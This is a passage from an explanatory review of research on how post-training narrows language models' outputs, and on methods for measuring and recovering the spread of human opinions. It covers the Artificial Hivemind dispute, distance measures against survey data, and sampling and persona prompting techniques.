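Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control argument directly on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the fall in embedding distance twice, once among all responses and once among correct responses only. If post-training had only removed wrong answers, the correct ones would have stayed as varied as before. The share of the fall that remained among correct responses was:

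- less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems
- 38% on MBPP, another set of programming problems
- 57% to 64% on the three maths tasks
- 83% on IFEval, which asks for texts that meet checkable conditions, such as a required format

Quality control therefore explains nearly all of the loss on one task but less than a fifth on IFEval, where it explains the least. IFEval is also the task most like an opinion question, since a text can meet its conditions and have almost any content. But the check covers only those conditions, so a rambling or foolish text can pass it, and some of the other 83% of the loss may still come from removing poor writing.

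Narrowed outputs can also concentrate on a wrong answer. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. For every model, the most frequent of 16 sampled answers was correct less often than the single most probable response, because the samples converged on the misconception.

PRISM has no correct answers, so its responses can't be split into correct and wrong ones. A language model judge preferred Think's and Instruct's responses to the base model's in more than 80% of comparisons, so quality did improve. But the judge compared responses one pair at a time, so its preferences don't measure variety across a set of 16 responses, which can all be excellent and still take the same side.

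Karouzos and colleagues also don't test the other half of Lake and colleagues' argument, that views move inside single responses. Suppose one model always recommends answer A, and another always writes a fair account of A, B and C. Sixteen samples from either model would be very similar, so embedding distance would score both models as collapsed. Karouzos and colleagues accept that their measures cannot show which perspectives disappear. The 78% loss on PRISM shows that a survey designer would get little new content by resampling a finished Olmo 3 model, but it doesn't show how many views each response contains.

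### The Artificial Hivemind

If each model converged on a different answer, a survey designer could recover some variety by sampling from many models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models converge on the same answers. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests with many valid answers, such as "Generate a joke about electric vehicles". For each of 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models.

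Jiang and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the distance that Karouzos and colleagues used, and they used a different embedding model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average. Responses varied only slightly more on requests that at least one human rater thought had over 20 reasonable answers, where the average similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.84 on the rest.

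In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the responses formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", and concluded that developers would need to change how they train models.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the clusters, the baseline and the conclusion. They repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and reanalysed 2,150 of the original responses, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them.

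#### The clusters

The two clusters came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such a plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in their data, and that three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all produced more than two groups. They also had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the original ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original responses, behind thieves at 4.5%, and dozens of other comparisons made up the rest.

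This corrects the description but does little to support the case for variety, since a pool in which nine responses in ten mention a river is more concentrated than one split evenly between two metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the concentration, but they argue that the shape of the distribution matters because the output already contains rare metaphors, which a better prompt might make more common. They also point out that time was an unusually favourable example for finding concentration, because it had less variety within each model than any of the other 11 topics they tried.

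#### The baseline

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, but almost any two texts on the same topic would exceed that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

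In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. This is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the baseline accounts for a large part of the reported similarity but not all of it. The newer models were also no more varied by the original measure, with an average similarity of 0.805 within each model.

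The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the 50 most similar responses were drawn at random from all 25 models, about 22 models would appear among them, and if no two models ever wrote alike, only one would. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but we can't tell whether it is high without knowing how many people would appear if 25 people each gave 50 answers.

#### The conclusion about prompting

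Jiang and colleagues called for changes to training because min-p sampling, a truncation rule, failed to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling rule doesn't show whether other remedies would work. They add that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity from using it.

They then tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised most of the embedding-based measures. The effective number of ideas changed much less. With the poet prompt, it rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. However, that model could not classify around 40% of responses to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% for the original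 request. Prompting can therefore change the measured variety without retraining, but it is unclear whether it yields more ideas or only more elaborate ways of expressing them.

### Compared with people

Neither side of this dispute had a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one through a crowdsourcing service but abandoned the attempt because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. They note that a river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might favour it too.

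*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from 23 open-weight models with answers that volunteers had written for an earlier open dataset. For each of 390 prompts in 13 languages, it used 50 responses per model and about three human answers. With the same embedding model as the earlier studies, the average similarity was 0.857 between responses from one model, 0.750 between responses from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

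The human figure supports Schaeffer and colleagues' complaint about the baseline. People answering the same prompt, with no model involved, cover nearly three quarters of the distance from 0.11, the figure for unrelated texts, to 0.857. This estimate is rough because the studies used different prompts. But Davey and colleagues found a remaining gap between a model and a group of people on every measure they tried. It appeared in all 13 languages with two other embedding models, and also with a measure that counts only shared strings of characters. The models' responses were four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every text to 500 characters barely changed the gap.

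Comparing one model with several people is the right test for a model that is supposed to stand in for a population, though it would be an unfair test of a single writer's range. On these figures, answers from different models are about halfway between answers from one model and answers from different people in how similar they are to each other. Pooling models therefore adds variety, but the pooled answers are still more alike than those of a handful of volunteers. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were more alike than those of different models, and where some small models' output was incoherent.

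A narrower claim than the original still holds. Repeated responses from a post-trained model are more alike than different people's answers, and responses from different models usually are too, though by a smaller margin. Jiang and colleagues have moved some way towards this claim. In their October 2026 revision, they describe the two clusters as visually prominent regions of a plot, acknowledge that unrelated responses are not a matched baseline, and call sampling methods an important part of the solution.

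These similarity figures don't measure how many different opinions the responses express. If a river and a thief can have a similarity of 0.7 because both answer the same request, an argument for car-free streets and an argument against them might too. Reading the responses and sorting them by content gave more informative results. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with metaphors, and Lake and colleagues did it with "yes", "no" and "both". Researchers can directly compare how often each kind of response appears with the answers of a real population.

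## Comparing a model's distribution with people's opinions

To find out whether a model's answers match a population's, researchers usually take questions from an opinion survey. A survey has a defined population and a fixed list of answers to each question, and its organisers have already counted how many people chose each answer. For each question, researchers write a prompt, extract a distribution over the same answers from the model, and calculate its distance from the survey's distribution. The average distance over all questions is the model's score. Researchers' choices in this procedure can change the score more than switching to a different model does.

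Many of these studies take their survey questions from OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA. OpinionQA, from 2023, uses the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which surveys US adults, and its answers can be broken down by groups such as Democrats or women. GlobalOpinionQA combines the World Values Survey with Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and gives the answers by country. Researchers often name the chosen population in the prompt, and sometimes include its answers to similar questions.

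### Distances on an ordered scale

Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers, but many survey questions use a scale. Suppose 40% of residents strongly support car-free streets, 30% somewhat support them, 20% somewhat oppose them and 10% strongly oppose them. Two models each misplace 10 points of probability:

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
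|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | | |
| Model X | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| Model Y | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.017 |

Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. For K ordered answers,

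W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summing over k from 1 to K − 1

where F(k) is the total share of the first k answers. Model X's error moves 10 points by one step and model Y's moves 10 points by three steps, so X is closer to the residents.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. By this measure Y is closer, because X gives no probability to an answer that a tenth of residents chose. Total variation distance is the same for both models. A survey designer who plans to average the answers would care most about Wasserstein distance, but one who needs every opinion represented should worry about the missing answer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking for missing answers separately, because any overall distance can be small even when an answer is missing.

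Some studies divide the Wasserstein distance by K − 1 and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match. A model with little information can still score high. For the residents above, a model that gives each answer 25% scores 0.83.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used this score in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* to compare models with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. They found surprisingly high alignment with Mongolia and suggested that models might have learned about its people indirectly, for example from regional media. In *Speak vs. Know*, the same researchers offer a simpler explanation, which is that Mongolians' answers and the percentages that models write are both spread almost evenly across the answer options.

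In the later study, Olmo 3.1 32B's stated distributions scored 0.892 for the United States and 0.888 for Mongolia, which ranked second among the 66 countries. A uniform guess, which gives every answer the same probability, scored 0.800 for the United States and 0.863 for Mongolia. The model therefore improved on the guess by 0.092 for the United States but by only 0.025 for Mongolia.

### Four ways to extract a distribution

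The quickest method is to label the answers A, B, C and so on, and read the log-probability of each letter as the first token of the response. Researchers convert these to probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. The method takes one run of the model, but it requires access to log-probabilities and a single-token label for each answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that reading a distribution over 300 airport codes from log-probabilities would take 300 to 900 runs, because each code can span several tokens.

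Researchers can also sample many full responses and count the answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this without showing the model any list of answers. The model replied in its own words, as if in an interview, and another language model matched each reply to a survey answer. The matching adds some error, since the second model agreed with a human on 74% of 200 test cases.

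A third method is to ask the model for a sequence of draws in one response, such as 30 letters in a row. Each letter can depend on the ones before it, as with lists of random numbers. The last method is to ask the model to state the distribution, which takes a single response and no counting.

First-token probabilities and repeated responses should agree if every response begins with the letter of its answer. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that they agreed closely on multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. They can differ when the model starts with something else. Suppose the first token is "My" 90% of the time, as in "My answer is A", and A, B and C have first-token probabilities of 2%, 5% and 3%. Rescaling those three to total 100% gives 20% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. But if the model picks A 88% of the time after "My answer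 is", about 81% of its full responses choose A.

A model's stated distribution can differ much more from the answers it gives. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked Llama 3.3 70B about travel destinations from Indianapolis and compared its repeated single choices with the percentages it stated. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms but 0.69 with natural logarithms, so the same number can mean a large difference or an almost total one. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report the base for this reason.

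### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed how much the method matters. They tested five models on OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The prompts named a group, and half of the tests also included that group's answers to similar questions. These were the average total variation distances for GPT-4:

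| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| First-token log-probabilities | 0.550 |
| Sequence of 30 draws | 0.278 |
| Log-probabilities with adjusted temperature | 0.273 |
| Stated distribution | 0.229 |
| Uniform guess | 0.363 |

GPT-4's log-probabilities matched people's opinions far worse than a uniform guess did, while its stated percentages matched them far better. Adjusting the temperature halved the log-probabilities' error, so much of that error came from GPT-4 putting too much probability on too few answers. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance from people's opinions fell only from 0.495 to 0.469.

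Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-sampling gap (they call it the knowledge-to-simulation gap) as the percentage by which the sequence's error exceeds that of the stated distribution. It was 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Part of this gap is unavoidable sampling noise, because even 30 perfect draws from the survey's own distribution would be an average distance of 0.115 from it. The first-token results don't have this noise, and they show a much larger gap.

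Newer models still have the gap. Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 American Trends Panel questions about the economy, covering the US public and six groups within it. They compared stated distributions with 100 sampled responses per question. The table shows the average total variation distances.

| Model | Stated | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
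| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.271 |

When sampled, all three post-trained models did worse than the uniform guess, even with the temperature raised to 1.5 to encourage variety. Claude Opus 4.6's stated distributions had about 50% of the uniform guess's error, compared with 62% for the best stated distributions in the 2024 study. This suggests progress, but the two studies used different questions and prompts.

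The base models' samples beat the uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance. The models often gave an answer the wrong share but put the misplaced probability on a neighbouring answer, which Wasserstein distance penalises less than a distant one. They also understated the differences between groups by about 30%, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

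*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on personality questionnaires and economic games. These tasks don't measure opinions, but the questionnaires also have ordered answers. The table shows Wasserstein distances for simulated respondents when the model was given only a person's demographic details and when it was given the person's answers to all the other questions.

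| Model | Simulated from demographics | Stated | Simulated from other answers | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Simulation was about twice as inaccurate as the stated distribution when the prompt gave only demographics, but slightly more accurate when it included the person's other answers. This is probably because the variety then came from differences between real people, so the model didn't have to produce it by sampling. Including other answers helps a survey designer who already has a partly completed questionnaire from each respondent, but not one who has no data.

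#### Why stated distributions score well

Stated distributions match the spread of people's answers better than log-probabilities do, but they are not much better at identifying the most popular answer. *Speak vs. Know* measured spread on a scale from 0 (all the probability on one answer) to 1 (an even split). Across six models and three sets of questions, the average spread was 0.75 for people's answers, 0.85 for stated distributions and 0.32 for log-probabilities. In a separate test of three models on the World Values Survey, the two methods' most probable answers were about equally close to people's most common answer.

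In the same test, the two methods gave different top answers on 37% of questions. *Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the two distributions, with weights that favour keeping the model's own top answer. Across the six models, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but also increased the distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The average describes the model's behaviour better than the stated distribution does, but the model doesn't sample its answers from that average.

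If stated distributions do well because they are spread out, they should do badly where people agree. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, found this when they asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were offensive or abusive. In one collection of posts about Brexit, where the human judges were unanimous on 69% of the texts, GPT-3.5's stated distributions were on average 0.36 from the judges' labels, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for repeated sampling. Repeated sampling did better mainly because of the unanimous cases. A comparison of methods should therefore include questions on which people agree as well as contested ones.

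### Option order, wording and language

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 million answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany. They gave ten models descriptions of real respondents and compared eight ways of getting an answer. The closest match to a group's actual answers came from asking the model to state a probability for each answer option, then averaging those probabilities over the people in the group.

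They also listed the answers in the original and the reverse order, with and without letters, and checked whether each simulated person's answer stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the larger models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities. They scored 0.74 when software forced them to write one of the permitted answers, and 0.76 when they answered freely and then classified their own response. With first-token probabilities, much of a measured opinion can therefore come from the order and lettering of the answers.

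Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options is a sensible way to correct for order bias, but it can also hide that bias. Suppose a model always picks the first option. On a yes-or-no question, averaging the two orders gives 50/50, which would match an evenly divided public even though the model's choices didn't depend on the question. Researchers should report the results for each order as well as the average.

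The wording of questions can also make it hard to compare a model's distribution with people's opinions. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which is mainly about correcting models' distributions with human data, includes a method that counts a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question. A model that answers yes to half of the paraphrases and no to the rest gets the same even split as a public in which half the people answer yes to any wording, even though the model's answers depend on the wording and the people's don't.

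Prompting a model in a population's language can bring its answers closer to that population's. Liu and colleagues translated their prompts into the languages of ten countries and compared eight models' stated distributions with each country's answers. Matching the language improved the alignment score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the prompt was in Chinese. Naming the country in an English prompt had almost the same effect (0.836), and naming it in a Chinese prompt gave 0.859.

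An earlier study of one model found no benefit from translation into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but it used log-probabilities. Language is also an imprecise way to select a population, since a prompt in Spanish could come from Mexico, Chile or Spain.

### Matching whole respondents

All the distances so far compare one question at a time. Suppose half the residents support car-free streets and half support higher fuel taxes, and they are the same people. A model that answers each question separately, with a 50% chance of yes, matches both results exactly. But its simulated respondents fall into four equal groups:

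| | Residents | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Support both | 50% | 25% |
| Support only car-free streets | 0% | 25% |
| Support only fuel taxes | 0% | 25% |
| Support neither | 50% | 25% |

Half of the simulated respondents hold a combination of views that no resident holds. The total variation distance between the simulated respondents and the residents is 0 on each question separately but 0.5 on the combinations. With ten such questions, only about one simulated respondent in 500 would hold a combination of views that some resident holds.

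Statisticians call the distribution of answers to a single question a marginal distribution, and the distribution over combinations of answers to several questions a joint distribution. Survey researchers often need the joint distribution, for example to find out whether a majority would support a package of policies. Stating a distribution for each question doesn't provide it, and a model can't practically write out the joint distribution for a long survey, because ten questions with four answers each have more than a million combinations.

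*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests part of the joint structure by calculating the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once for people and once for the model. It checks whether the same pairs are strongly related in both, and separately how much the correlations differ in size. Both checks are necessary. If every correlation in the model's answers were half as strong as in people's answers, the pattern would match perfectly, but the simulated public would have much less consistent views than the real one.

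Models can also be too consistent. In its review of earlier studies, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated philosophers' answers were more strongly correlated across questions than real philosophers' answers. It also cites evidence that models estimate the association between two attitudes in a whole population fairly well. The knowledge-sampling gap may therefore extend to correlations between opinions.

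*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found a similar failure in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. The models roughly matched how often people chose each feature, but they did not reliably reproduce the combinations people chose. These experiments are meant to measure trade-offs between features, so matching each feature separately is of little use.

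Putting a respondent's earlier answers into the next prompt lets the model take them into account, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) raises this problem, which statisticians know from methods for filling in missing data. Suppose a model answers in favor of car-free streets 50% of the time when that question comes first, and then in favor of fuel taxes in 90% of those cases, so it favors both 45% of the time. If fuel taxes come first, it might favor them 30% of the time and then car-free streets in 90% of those cases, so it favors both 27% of the time. The model's answers therefore represent a different population for each order.

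A model can also generate coherent respondents but get the totals wrong. For example, its respondents could all support both policies or neither, as in the real city, but the model could wrongly make 80% of them supporters. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) therefore uses one model to estimate the share of each answer and another to generate complete questionnaires, then adjusts how often it selects each questionnaire to match those shares.

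*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares language models with a Gaussian copula, an older statistical method that generates simulated respondents with the right share of each answer and the right correlations between answers. The copula needs human answers to the same questions, so it can't replace a survey that hasn't been run. But where those answers exist, a language model that does no better than the copula adds nothing on these measures.

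### Open-ended answers

When people answer in their own words, there is no list of answers over which to calculate a distance. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, instead measure how much of the range of human responses a model reaches. They turn every response into an embedding and set a radius ε, based on the typical distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. A human response counts as covered if at least one model response lies within that radius:

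coverage = (human responses within ε of a model response) / (all human responses)

A second measure is the share of model responses within ε of a human response. It distinguishes unusual but human-like responses from text unlike anything people wrote. As a benchmark, Yang and colleagues calculate both measures for a second, equally large group of human responses.

One study compared five post-trained models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, with two groups of people on three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The second group of people covered about 89% of the first group's responses in each task, while the models covered an average of 35%, 39% and 47%, respectively. Yet between 94% and 98% of the models' responses were close to a human one, a higher share than for the second group of people. The models wrote plausible responses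 from a narrow part of the human range, and their coverage was worst for unusual human responses.

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased coverage of the rope ideas from 21% to 50%, but also produced more outputs unlike any human response. Each additional model in a pool of several models increased coverage by less, and the pool still covered less than the second group of people did.

The fan fiction comparison is less reliable than the others because the human texts came from a website where people wrote for other fans, not in response to the prompt. Part of the gap may reflect this different setting. The coverage figures also depend on the radius. The models' coverage of rope ideas was 40% of the human benchmark, but it fell to 21% with a smaller radius and rose to 60% with a larger one. Even so, coverage stayed below the benchmark in all three tasks.

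None of these tasks involves giving opinions, though Yang and colleagues suggest extending the method to written survey answers. Coverage would then complement the distances by showing which views appear at all across many samples, though not whether they appear in the right proportions. In the street example, suppose responses that favour the same answer are close together and responses that favour different answers are far apart. A model that always favours A covers 50% of residents. A hundred samples from the 88/7/5 model would almost certainly cover everyone, although its total variation distance is 0.38.

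### Errors in the human data

Even a model that matched the population exactly would score a distance above 0, because surveys question only a sample of the population. If a model's distribution were the same as the residents' 50/30/20, its expected total variation distance would be about 0.05 from a survey of 100 residents and about 0.02 from a survey of 1,000. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

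Researchers can estimate this minimum by resampling the human answers and measuring how far the resampled distribution is from the original. Huang and colleagues did this and found that the best model's distance was on average 4.6 times the minimum, so noise in the human data explains only a small part of the models' error. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, which used 263 people, the highest realistic score was about 0.83 out of 1 because of sampling error, so a model scoring 0.80 would be close to the limit.

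The problem is worse when only a few people judge each item. Most texts in one of Pavlovic and Poesio's collections had two or three judges. With two judges, the measured split can only be 0/100, 50/50 or 100/0, so a model that correctly estimated a 70/30 split in the wider population would always appear wrong.

Other errors don't shrink with a larger sample. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 survey, and opinions may have changed in between. They also left out people who refused to answer, as many studies do, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the models match those people's opinions.

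A model may also state an accurate distribution because it memorised published survey results from its training data. Ahnert and colleagues guarded against this by including the 2025 German election, which took place after developers had collected most of the models' training data. The methods that best predicted individual votes in the 2017 election were also the best for 2025, so their advantage probably doesn't depend on memorised results.

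## Getting several views by prompting

Most people who use a language model can't change its weights, but they can change the prompt. A model that favours answer A in 88% of its single replies to the street question may still be able to list all three positions, state what share of residents holds each one, or answer as a particular kind of resident. Several methods use these abilities.

### Verbalized sampling

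Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a way around mode collapse, which they attribute partly to raters' typicality bias. The user adds an instruction to the ordinary request, asking the model to write five responses sampled at random from the full distribution and to give each a numerical probability. A program can then draw one of the responses, using the probabilities as weights.

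The argument for the method starts from a model that has collapsed completely, so it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If asked for one answer to the street question, it always gives A. If asked for a list of different answers, it always gives A, B, C, and picking at random from that list selects each answer a third of the time. If asked for answers with probabilities, it also gives a fixed reply, but the probabilities can be unequal, such as 50%, 30% and 20%, and a weighted draw will follow them. The argument does not show that these probabilities are right.

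To check the probabilities a model states, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, name US states and give each a probability. The average over ten replies was close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pre-training text (the KL divergence was 0.12). When asked for a single state, the model repeatedly named California and Texas. These results support the claim that the method can recover a distribution of text, but they aren't evidence that it matches any population's opinions.

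Most of the experiments are about creative writing, and the table shows results for poems. Diversity is the average embedding distance between responses, as a percentage, and quality is a score from another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Diversity, single request | Diversity, verbalized | Quality, single request | Quality, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 68.6 | 63.7 |
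| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 28.2 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2 | 22.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.4 | 28.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.5 |

Across poems, stories and jokes, the responses were on average 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from single requests. Average quality was comparable, as Zhang and colleagues report, but GPT-4.1 and Llama lost five to seven points on poems and about the same on stories. Letting the model reason before it writes the list raised the quality score of Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems to 73.4 but lowered GPT-4.1's to 60.5. Quality also drops when the list gets too long, so a large sample still takes many requests.

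The probabilities contribute less than the name "verbalized sampling" suggests. In the writing tests, Zhang and colleagues measured every text on the lists and did not use the probabilities to draw from them. They also tried plain lists without probabilities, and had people rate how much paired responses differed, from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with plain lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so nearly all of the gain came from requesting a list. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities made more of a difference.

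*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling, which asks for probabilities along with the answers, does about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's coverage with up to 100 answers was 93% with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with verbalized sampling.

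One experiment compared the method with people, using recorded conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give some of a small payment to a children's charity. The model played the person being persuaded. At each turn it wrote several possible replies, and a program picked one at random. The final donations were closer to the real ones than when the model wrote a single reply each time. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the real conversations.

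Some ways of increasing variety suit poetry better than polling. One version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt allows only responses with a probability below 10%, and lowering that limit increases diversity further. In the residents example, a 10% limit would exclude all three positions. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly told models to work out what most language models would write and then write something else. Using that instruction on the street question would make A less likely, whatever share of the residents supports it.

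### Drawing from a stated distribution

When a question has a fixed list of answers, the designer can prompt the model to estimate what share of the residents would choose each one. A separate program checks that the shares sum to 100% and draws an answer at random, using those shares as probabilities. If the designer needs text, a second prompt can instruct the model to write a response in favour of the answer drawn.

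Having a program draw answers according to the model's stated percentages removes the knowledge-sampling gap, because the model no longer has to choose at random. Drawing more answers does not correct the error in those percentages.

The method also needs far fewer requests than repeated sampling. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* estimates that measuring the rarer choices among 300 airports would take thousands of single-choice requests, while getting a stated distribution takes one. On 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between requesting a stated distribution and verbalized sampling, which is unsurprising because the two prompts request almost the same thing.

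### Verbalized rejection sampling

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) leave part of the random choice to the model. They adapt rejection sampling, a statistical method in which a program draws candidates from a simple distribution Q and discards some so that the rest follow a target distribution P. In their version, the prompt describes P and Q in words and gives one candidate. The model writes an explanation and then a letter, T to accept the candidate or F to reject it. After a rejection, the program draws another candidate.

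The correct probability of accepting a candidate x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) over all outcomes. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the program proposes heads and tails equally often. The ratios are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for heads and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for tails, so M is 1.4. The model should accept heads with probability 1 and tails with probability 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. Of 1,000 proposals, about 500 are heads, and the model keeps them all. It keeps about 214 of the 500 tails. That leaves 714 outcomes, of which 70% are heads.

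This can help even though a model that can't toss a biased coin now has to toss another one, accepting tails 43% of the time. The decision about heads requires no randomness, and an error in how often the model accepts tails has a smaller effect on the final share of tails. If the model accepts tails with probability a, that share is a/(1 + a). Accepting 30% instead of 43% gives 23% tails instead of 30%, so an error of 13 points shrinks to 7. A model that rejected all tails would still produce only heads.

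Xiao and colleagues also derive a condition under which the method has a smaller worst-case error than direct sampling. They assume that the model's errors are equally large in both tasks, and that the model makes no errors when acceptance is certain. For the 70% coin, the condition holds if the errors stay below 43 percentage points.

The experiment tested four models on 101 coins, with probabilities from 0% to 100%, and collected 100 samples for each coin. Llama 3.1 70B's average total variation distance from the target fell from about 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03, because 100 tosses rarely match the coin's bias exactly. The other three models also improved, and in most cases the error fell by more than half. Rewording the direct request was less reliable. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes halved Llama's error compared with stating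 only one, but the best wording differed between models.

Some of the gain came from the new prompt. Llama's error was 0.12 when the program always proposed the same outcome, which removed the outside randomness. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the algorithm. Llama's explanations often left M out of the calculation, but telling it to include M made the full method slightly worse. Llama's success therefore does not seem to come from working out the formula correctly.

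The advantage also shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. In a smaller test, the method cut Llama's error by 61% for a single coin toss but by only 33% for the number of heads in five tosses. If the method proposed A, B and C equally often for the street question, the model would have to accept every A, 60% of the Bs and 40% of the Cs.

Xiao and colleagues agree that an ordinary random number generator is better where one is available. Their method is meant for settings where a model can't run code, and for distributions that someone can describe or illustrate but not write down as numbers. If a designer already has percentages, the method adds computation and error for no benefit, because the program that proposes the candidates could draw the answers directly.

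### Personas and weighted mixtures

Another approach is to describe a person in the prompt and have the model answer as that person. The designer repeats this for many personas from different groups and averages the answers, weighting each group by its share of the population, p(y) = Σ w_g p(y | g). A census can supply the weights w_g, but the group distributions p(y | g) come from the model.

Suppose 60% of the residents don't own a car and split 70/25/5 between A, B and C, while the 40% who do own one split 20/37.5/42.5. The weighted average is 50/30/20, which matches the split among all residents. Now suppose the model answers A for every resident without a car and C for every car owner. With the same correct weights, the result is 60/0/40, which is 0.30 from the residents' split. Other weights would not help, because the model never answers B for either group.

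More generally, if the weights are right, the error in the total is the weighted sum of the errors in the groups:

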